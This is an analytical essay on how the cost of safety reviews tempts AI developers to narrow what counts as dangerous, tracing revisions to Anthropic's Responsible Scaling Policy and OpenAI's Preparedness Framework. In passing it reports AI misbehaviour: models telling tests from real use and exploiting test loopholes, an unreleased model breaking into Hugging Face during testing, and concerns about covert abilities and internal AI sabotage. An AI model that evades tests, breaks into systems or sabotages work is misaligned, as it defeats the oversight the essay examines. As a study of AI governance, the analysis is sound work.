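# Incentives to narrow what counts as dangerous when oversight is costly

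## How the cost of a review presses on the definition of what needs it

Many safety rules require a review or added protections once a bank, a virus experiment, an aircraft system or an AI model is classified as dangerous. These take time and money, so whoever must provide them has a reason to prefer that few things count as dangerous. In AI the burden is already large. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on it used software tools to monitor all of Astra's work, and OpenAI estimates that such monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that being monitored. The company also paused about two weeks of training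 and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 18 the company was rewriting the policy that defines "critical".

OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and released it on September 3 with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). But the same company wrote the definition, ran the tests, judged the result and bore the consequences, an arrangement that is also common outside AI.

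A review trigger is a condition that obliges someone to carry out a review or add safeguards. Some triggers are notches, points at which a tiny change in size or score brings a large jump in obligations. For example, an investment fund may have a supervisor only if it exceeds a size limit. The regulatory perimeter is the line between the activities a rule covers and those it does not. Under self-classification, the party that would bear the burden of a review decides whether it applies. Narrowing means changing, interpreting or measuring a category so that fewer things fall into it, whether or not that is justified.

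Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity to fall outside a rule without changing much of its substance. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's definition, in which the parties to a deal exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that would control its managers better by incorporating in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax, although its business is the same either way. He regards such planning as perfectly rational so long as the savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

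### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it does about them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had followed by mid-2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. Many of the measures are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but that is changing. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires one from every company that signs it (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026).

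A framework is at its core a conditional promise. Company staff and outside experts work out how someone might cause mass harm with a model's help, and which ability the plan would need. One of Meta's scenarios, about biological weapons, requires PhD-level proficiency in biology. The required ability, at a stated level, becomes a capability threshold, and the company tests its new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards, including misuse filters, security controls and monitoring, and then judge whether the safeguarded model is fit to release or train further. If the model falls short, the company has a rule-out, a finding that the threshold does not apply, and has no extra duties. A company can also impose those duties on itself whenever it lacks a rule-out, as OpenAI did with Astra. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the if-then form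 keeps companies from spending on safeguards too early or acting too late.

Companies could have chosen other triggers. A limit on training compute is easy to check, but it misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones. A limit on estimated deaths or losses would track what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate those numbers well. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise, and most frameworks use them. These thresholds leave room for discretion because someone, usually the developer, has to decide what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. The thresholds also differ in kind. OpenAI's threshold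 for hacking depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on the expected harm, so the same model could be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's.

### When it pays to declare

A small model makes the incentive exact. A developer thinks its new AI system is dangerous with probability p. Declaring it dangerous costs C, which covers the safeguards, the delay and the lost sales. If the system is dangerous and the developer has not declared it, the world suffers harm H. The developer bears a share s of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers for instance, and with probability q it also pays a fine F. Assume that the safeguards, once in place, prevent the harm. Silence then costs the developer p(sH + qF) on average, while declaring costs C for certain. The developer declares only if

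p > C / (sH + qF).

For illustration, let C be $50 million, H $10 billion, s 2 percent, q 10 percent and F $1 million. (For scale, California's and New York's AI laws count damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, according to Anterola and colleagues.) The developer's share of the harm is then $200 million and the expected fine is $100,000, so the developer declares only when it thinks danger is at least 25 percent likely. Someone who weighed the whole harm would compare C with pH and declare at 0.5 percent.

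Between those two figures, the developer does not report a system that it should report. For example, if a system has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, the expected harm is $1 billion and preventing it would cost $50 million, but the developer's own expected loss is only about $20 million.

| What changes | Developer declares above | Cut-off if the whole harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0.5% |
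| Declaring costs $500 million | 250%, so never | 5% |
| The fine is certain (q = 100%) | 24.9% | 0.5% |
| The fine is $1 billion | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| The developer bears 10% of the harm | 5% | 0.5% |
| Safeguards prevent only half the harm | 50% | 1% |

If declaring costs ten times as much, the developer's cut-off rises above 100 percent and no review is triggered, even for a system the developer is certain is dangerous. A $1 million fine makes little difference, however likely detection is. As long as the fine is small, the ratio between the two cut-offs is 1/s, here 50 to 1. Cheaper reviews are well worth having because they lower both cut-offs, but they lower them by the same proportion. The ratio shrinks only if the developer bears more of the harm or faces a penalty comparable in size to the harm.

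The model leaves out a good deal, including the trust a company may gain from customers, regulators and its own staff by declaring. Some companies do declare on weak evidence. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Astra is another case. The formula gives the direction and strength of the financial incentive, but does not predict that no company will declare.

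### The boundary problem

Banking regulation faces the same pressure. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the economist Charles Goodhart argued that any effective regulation will put the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business will move to the firms outside. He said his own proposal for bank capital would have this problem too.

He developed the argument in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report with Markus Brunnermeier and three others. In good times money moves to unregulated firms, where returns are higher, and regulated firms open unregulated businesses to follow it. In a crisis the money rushes back, and the unregulated firms have to sell assets at any price. Britain had a version of this in the early 1970s. Much property lending had moved to "fringe banks" outside the controls, and after the property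 market collapsed in autumn 1973, the Bank of England found that it had to rescue the better ones anyway. Parliament extended regulation to all banks in 1979.

The 2009 report also remarks that a rule may be ineffective if those it regulates are not looking for ways around it. The point applies far outside finance. Any rule that burdens those it regulates puts pressure on its definitions, so that pressure is not a sign of a bad rule.

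In Goodhart's case, the boundary of regulation stays fixed and business moves outside it. A company that classifies its own products can instead keep its business the same and change the definition of what needs review, which a bank cannot do.

### Five ways out of a category

The party responsible for something can keep it out of a category that requires costly review by changing the thing itself, rewriting the definition, reading the existing wording narrowly, choosing a more lenient measurement, or splitting or relabeling the work.

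Rule-makers often hope that people will avoid review by changing the thing being regulated. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* proposes closer supervision for hedge funds above a certain size and expects most funds to stay small to avoid it, which "would be all to the good", since a small fund can fail without bringing down a market. The report acknowledges that funds would then cluster just below the threshold. Statisticians call this bunching and use it as evidence of avoidance. Whether the bunching is harmless depends on how well the threshold tracks the danger. Size is a fair proxy for the damage a failing fund can do, but computing power is a poorer proxy for what an AI model can do. A developer that trains just under a compute limit may therefore have reduced the computing power without reducing the danger.

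Changing the definition of what needs review does not change the system being reviewed. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that the next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change removed the figure that outsiders could have used to check how the company interpreted the threshold, though it did not necessarily make the category smaller.

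A company can narrow what counts as dangerous without editing its definition if the wording is vague. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses the phrases "sufficient uplift" and "at severe scale", the second describing the added harm. One analyst may take "severe" to mean a billion dollars of harm and another a hundred billion, and both readings fit the text. Nobody outside the company would see the difference, because the published text has not changed.

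Measurement leaves nearly as much room to avoid review. An AI model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. A short test with poor tools yields a low score without any falsification. Banks do something similar with timing, holding extra liquid assets on the day of the annual balance sheet and letting them go afterwards. Goodhart and his co-authors wanted banks to report a quarterly average instead.

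Pollman describes several cases of relabelling in which technology companies left their service to users unchanged. Uber arranged its business so that its drivers did not count as employees. The internet radio service Pandora bought a broadcast station to count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. Before the EU's privacy law took effect, Facebook moved 1.5 billion users from its Irish office's terms to those of its American headquarters.

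Only changing the thing itself reduces danger directly. Splitting it can do this where size is the hazard, though ten small funds that hold the same assets may fail together as one big fund would. A new definition, a narrow reading or a more lenient test leaves the model, the virus or the aircraft as dangerous as before. These can help only indirectly, by freeing reviewers for the cases that matter if the old category was full of harmless ones.

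### Why honest people narrow categories

This can happen without anyone lying. Evidence on what AI systems can do arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a team's evidence fits any probability of danger from 10 to 40 percent and the cut-off is 25 percent, the team can honestly defend an answer on either side. Motivated reasoning, the habit of demanding more proof of an unwelcome conclusion than of a welcome one, will then push the team towards the answer it prefers. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described this sort of pressure from inside a company. With a cut-off of 0.5 percent, the same ambiguity would not affect the answer, because the whole range lies above it. Requiring safeguards whenever danger has not been ruled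 out has a similar effect, because doubt then counts in favour of the safeguards.

Competitors add to the pressure to narrow the definition. They raise C because customers lost to a delay can go to them instead, and they reduce the good that one company's safeguards can do if they sell the same ability without them. Anterola and colleagues expect a company with stricter triggers to face pressure to match the weakest, and several frameworks already allow for this. Google writes, in a passage quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protections, but it must first confirm that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, must say so publicly, and must stay more protective than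 the rival.

A category can shrink even when nobody changes its definition. Several companies judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. As the available models improve, the same ability adds less, so a system that would have crossed the line two years ago no longer does. Many releases that each add too little to count can together add a lot of danger, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A company could instead use a fixed baseline, such as what was available in 2023. That would stop the category from shrinking this way, but it would put a careful company at a disadvantage if others did not do the same.

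Regulators often have their own reasons to keep the definition narrow. If a supervisor with a small staff defines danger broadly, it has to review many cases, most of them harmless. The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection to broad compute limits, which it says could "inundate evaluators" with large but benign models. (Its members would be the ones under review, but the objection holds regardless.) Goodhart and his co-authors, who do not favor light regulation, also want supervision for only "a handful" of the largest hedge funds and broker-dealers. Regulators face political pressure as well, because a rule that restrains a boom is unpopular with borrowers, banks and politicians while the boom lasts, and if it averts the crash, it will look unnecessary.

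Holding arbitrage back therefore takes several constraints at once. On a University of Oxford law blog (2019), Pollman adopts Fleischer's list of them: the law itself, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. Self-classification removes some of these. A company that reads its own policy narrowly faces almost no transaction costs, and where the policy is voluntary there may be no law to break.

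### Telling revision from drift

The category still has to be able to change. Companies wrote the first frameworks before the systems they cover existed, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, says any legal threshold for audits must be open to change because the technology moves so fast. Revisions are frequent, and Anthropic lists three versions of its framework that took effect between late April and early July 2026. It is hard to tell whether a revision corrects the category or weakens oversight, and four questions help.

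It matters whether a company changes its definition of what needs review before or after it knows a model's test results. Before testing, the company cannot be sure which of its products the change will benefit, but it knows once it has the scores.

California requires a company to publish a justification within thirty days of a material change to its framework, and the EU's code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. But a company can give a reason without listing every change. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions. For eight of those pairs, the company had published some account of the revision, but 64 percent of the material changes could not be fully identified from it. That was true of 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

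One test of a change to the definition is whether new evidence about danger supports it. Learning that a review is expensive doesn't show whether the model is safe. A series of large models that all turned out harmless, however, would be a good argument for raising a compute limit.

Another question is who gained from the revision. If the new definition no longer covers the reviser's own next product, the answers to the other questions need to be strong. A revision can be both correct and profitable, so knowing who gained isn't enough to judge it.

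Counting weakened commitments also cannot show whether the cost of a review narrows the definition of what needs one. Of the existing commitments that changed materially in Zhu's sample, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, but the share falls to about 48 percent when 173 new commitments are included. The sample also covers commitments of every kind, and only a small part of them are triggers and thresholds. Language models helped with the coding and carried out all the reliability checks, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

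The questions work better on single cases. Google DeepMind removed "2x", the only number in its research threshold, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. That is an odd description of a change that gave the company more latitude in applying its own threshold. OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026 looks bad on timing, because the company already had Astra's results when it announced the change, but it looks much better on evidence. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

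## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has issued nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Its public changelog lets outsiders follow most of the changes to its review triggers one at a time. The record is mixed. Anthropic removed one threshold two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to show that its newest model was below that threshold. But it also adopted demanding safeguards without proof that its models needed them, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met the threshold it has redefined most often.

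### Looser tests and a heavier burden of proof

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. A model at ASL-3 needed stronger protection against misuse and theft than one at ASL-2. Anthropic described those two levels in detail, left ASL-4 and above for later, and committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Testers had to run evaluations every three months, devote 1 percent of compute to elicitation, and keep a safety margin between the tested model and the threshold equal to a sixfold scale-up.

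A year later Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. Its latest tests were three days late. Some left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed for the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. In Version 2.0, of October 2024, it then lengthened the interval between tests to six months and replaced the 1 percent and sixfold figures with general requirements.

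Anthropic relaxed rules it had just broken, which invites suspicion even though it reported the breaches itself. Its reasons concern the quality of the tests. It found that the three-month deadline pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict a sixfold margin with confidence. The second reason is strong, because a margin that testers cannot measure offers no protection. The first is weaker, because doubling the interval is a large remedy for a three-day delay. Either way, outsiders lost figures they could have used to check how hard Anthropic was testing.

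Version 2.0 also included a change that was inconvenient for Anthropic. The company had relied on tests specified in advance. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so if they couldn't settle the question, that counted against the model. Seven months later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because of this rule.

Anthropic did remove one trigger for stronger safeguards in 2024. Version 1.0 had required them for a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. In Version 2.0, this ability prompts only further tests and preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original level provisionally and no longer believed that such abilities called for ASL-3. This explanation concerns danger, but the changelog gives no evidence for it. Version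 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, which has since mattered far more.

Anthropic also broadened the conditions under which it could loosen its restrictions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could do so in a much more ordinary situation, when a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

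Version 2.1, of March 2025, mostly added thresholds. It introduced one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and it split the AI research threshold into two levels. But Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the old promise would have required Anthropic to define the tests before it built the more dangerous models.

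### Insiders and the activation of ASL-3

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, six weeks after version 2.1, and amended a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. The only insiders that version 2.1 expressly excused the company from stopping were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider and any state-compromised one. The standard therefore no longer required the company to stop a skilled employee who meant to sell the weights, or a less skilled one working for a foreign state.

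The same models still needed ASL-3 protection, but against fewer attackers. The changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a separate reason for each threat. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic fears that large numbers of people could get an unguarded model, and it thinks a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards on every topic) is more likely than theft to cause that. For automated AI research, it mainly fears sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which requires no theft.

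These arguments are about danger and have some force. But Anthropic could have made them in March, and it cites no finding from the six weeks in between. A single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, so the case depends on how unlikely that is, and Anthropic gives no figure for that probability. The timing is a more serious problem, because the company activated the ASL-3 standard later in May and so eased the requirement just before it had to meet it.

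Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, has given an account that suggests the change resolved an internal disagreement more than it weakened the standard. Some staff had believed the standard should stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access to the weights, while others had assumed a lower bar. Karnofsky considers the stricter aim unrealistic in the time available, and he thinks the company would probably have met the lower one even without some of the special controls it built. Anthropic therefore resolved an unclear requirement by choosing the interpretation it could meet. That interpretation may have been sensible, but Anthropic chose it for a requirement that it had to meet itself.

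The activation does not fit a simple story of narrowing. Anthropic had no proof that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a company looking only for a reason to avoid the safeguards could have cited that. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They required work from many departments and caused occasional friction with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked.

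It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have done the same under the March wording. If its security could not stop a skilled insider, activating the standard in May would have required Anthropic to openly violate it or delay the release. The footnote may have allowed Anthropic to make the declaration without doing either.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls the position it was in the "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nine months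 after the activation, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event it could present as evidence to governments and other companies. Instead, it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that uncertainty persuades few people outside the company.

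Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower of the two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully do the job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had identified and reduced the risks from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

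Anthropic had applied the safeguards in biology because of doubt alone, but here it relied on a subjective judgment to conclude that the formal duty did not apply. It still did much of the work that the duty would have required. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published a report for Opus 4.6, but the promise was not part of the policy. Two weeks after the determination, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped the entry-level threshold.

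Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, has described the pressure on such judgments. He had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. People at the company generally understood that the next thresholds, for helping state weapons programs and for dramatically speeding up AI research, would require weights that state-backed hackers could not steal. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company extreme damage with, in his view, little benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but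 he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

His evidence of pressure deserves weight because it is awkward for his employer, although it also supports a change he had been urging since February 2025. His assurance about the calls deserves less weight, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion are poor judges of whether the pressure swayed them, and few calls will look unreasonable when the evidence is ambiguous.

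Karnofsky concludes from this experience that excessive consequences distort how companies assess risk. If declaring a danger means halting the business, staff must constantly argue either that the danger is absent or that the safeguards are adequate, and the company learns less about its own models. He would accept weaker consequences in exchange for staff reporting risks more candidly. Someone who agrees with his diagnosis could still prefer to keep the consequences and have someone else assess the danger.

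### What version 3.0 gave up

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a "public commitment" that Anthropic would neither train nor release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language and the promise to pause that it implied. It divided the remaining safeguards into those that Anthropic will provide whatever its rivals do and those that it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone. The ASL-3 protections stayed in the first group, while security against theft by states moved to the second.

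Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. The company also points to the difficulty of meeting the higher levels. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

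This argument does not imply that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Removing the pause therefore fails the test of whether new evidence about danger supports the change, and it plainly benefits Anthropic. In its favor, Anthropic openly changed what follows from a finding of danger, whereas a less open company could have kept the promise and made sure never to reach that finding. The rewrite was not a reaction to Opus 4.6, since Karnofsky's campaign began a year earlier, but it came when Anthropic expected to reach the thresholds with burdensome requirements soon.

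Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny that a worrying report will not. They also fear that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's framework, will copy the retreat without adopting the new transparency that came with it. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be lobbying harder for regulation. Anthropic also could have given up less, for example by committing to minimum staffing for its safety goals or to board approval before releasing a model above a certain level.

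Williams and Freund changed their minds after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honored it, which in its own view would have put it behind less careful rivals. It could also have kept the commitment but used the exemption for rivals' behavior, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer that the company openly admit what it will not do. They also doubted all along that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, version 3.0 reduced public safety less than the text suggests, but Anthropic had also promised more in earlier versions than it could deliver.

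Version 3.0 also changed the list of dangers. It added a category for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. This category partly replaces the abandoned entry-level threshold and is broader in one respect, since a model can qualify with only "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel kinds. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with a reference to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never given a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals and guess that Anthropic now thinks such risks are unlikely to reach catastrophic scale. That view looks doubtful for hacking, because less than six months later OpenAI could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra. Dropping a category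 without giving a reason is the hardest kind of narrowing to defend, because outsiders cannot test the reasoning.

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53, which it meets through a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense rather than a statutory one. This separation keeps the policy short and lets it cover dangers that a statute leaves out. It also lets Anthropic decide which of its promises to include in the document it writes for the regulator. If the law requires the company to justify changes only to that document, it can weaken a promise in the voluntary policy without a legal duty to explain why.

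### Risk reports

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must go further than a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. It must judge the overall level of danger from all the company's released models, and from internal ones whose risks significantly exceed those already covered. Anthropic has to acknowledge when the absolute danger is significant, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board, must both approve.

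These rules guard against a category that shrinks only because everyone else's models have improved, but they leave most of the judgment to the company. Outside review is required if the trust requests it. Otherwise, it is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version has redactions that matter to an assessment of the risk. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions matter. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start at a somewhat lower level of capability, and says that the current level partly reflects a shortage of time.

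Anthropic has sought reviews before the threshold required them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the nonprofit evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

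### Redefining automated research

Since version 3.0, the threshold for automated AI research has determined when heavily redacted reports need outside review and when Anthropic must do its most ambitious security work. Its wording therefore matters a good deal, and it has changed repeatedly.

| Version | What meets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development | Stronger safeguards |
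| 2.1, March 2025, lower level | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | An affirmative case on misalignment |
| 2.1, March 2025, upper level | A model that can dramatically speed up effective scaling, the combined growth of computing power and efficiency | Much stronger security, in practice perhaps a pause |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Safety goals, and outside review of heavily redacted reports |
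| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, explicitly of progress and not of researchers' productivity | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress at double both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate seen without it; or models able to replace all research staff at competitive cost | As in 3.0 |

The largest step was removing the lower level. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously interpreted the upper level as compressing two years of progress into one, so version 3.0 kept the higher level and dropped the one that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached. The new sabotage category and the Risk Reports cover some of what the lower level covered. Still, Anthropic now had to describe the risks instead of showing that they were acceptable, and it made this change just after admitting that its grounds for ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached the lower level were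 shaky.

Readers had noticed that "doubling" in version 3.0 could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress. On its website Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but in the formal changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, made to fit its underlying intent. The changelog's description is fairer, because under the productivity reading the threshold became harder to reach between February and April.

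A numerical example in version 3.4 shows how high the threshold is. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Gains compound, so two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To double the pace, a developer has to achieve roughly that gain in one year.

Anthropic added another condition in July. To meet the threshold under version 3.4, the pace of progress must also be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, perhaps because computing power had become harder to obtain, and AI tools brought it back to that speed, AI would be responsible for half the progress but the threshold would not be met. The company's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway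 self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little ground for expecting acceleration. That reasoning is coherent, but the condition also excludes a situation in which AI already does a great deal of the research, which might worry people for other reasons, such as how well humans can still follow the work.

The remaining updates of 2026 had less effect on the triggers. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the trust power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews itself. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons, which now covers models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a well-funded team. The only reason given in the changelog is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", so an outsider cannot tell whether the change corrected the threshold or weakened it. Version 3.4 reduced guaranteed access to the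 unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, but it also required the company to disclose every redaction in general terms.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic soon had to apply the July wording, and its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had access to the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. That is so close to 2 that the choice of baseline could decide whether the factor was below 2, and Anthropic had changed the baseline on July 8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the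 relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

One result just under the limit does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold, and its next disclosures are hard to reconcile with that explanation. On November 2, in a prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met. The two statements are compatible because a doubling counts under the policy whether Anthropic observes it or expects it, and the company based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress.

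The word "expect" made the trigger broader. A company that wanted to delay could have waited for benchmarks to show faster progress, which they do only after the research behind it has been done. Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

The declaration is also what one would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. Under version 2.2, a finding of dramatic acceleration might have forced a pause. Under version 3.4, it commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better attacks on its own safeguards, but the business can continue. However, Anthropic made the finding in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that conceals a material risk from them. The policy change therefore gave Anthropic less to lose by declaring, while the risk of a lawsuit gave it a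 reason not to stay silent, and one case cannot separate the two effects. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said publicly which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it declared the threshold met early, on time or late.

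## OpenAI's cybersecurity risk levels, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its thresholds, but OpenAI has published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and April 2025. Arguments about the framework are therefore mostly about how OpenAI interprets it. In February 2026, OpenAI read an extra condition into a requirement that otherwise seemed to cover its newest coding model. Six months later, OpenAI could have used loose wording to argue that a far more capable model fell short of the top level, but it did not.

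### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category, with its own thresholds and tests, if the harm it might cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three groups of abilities met these criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

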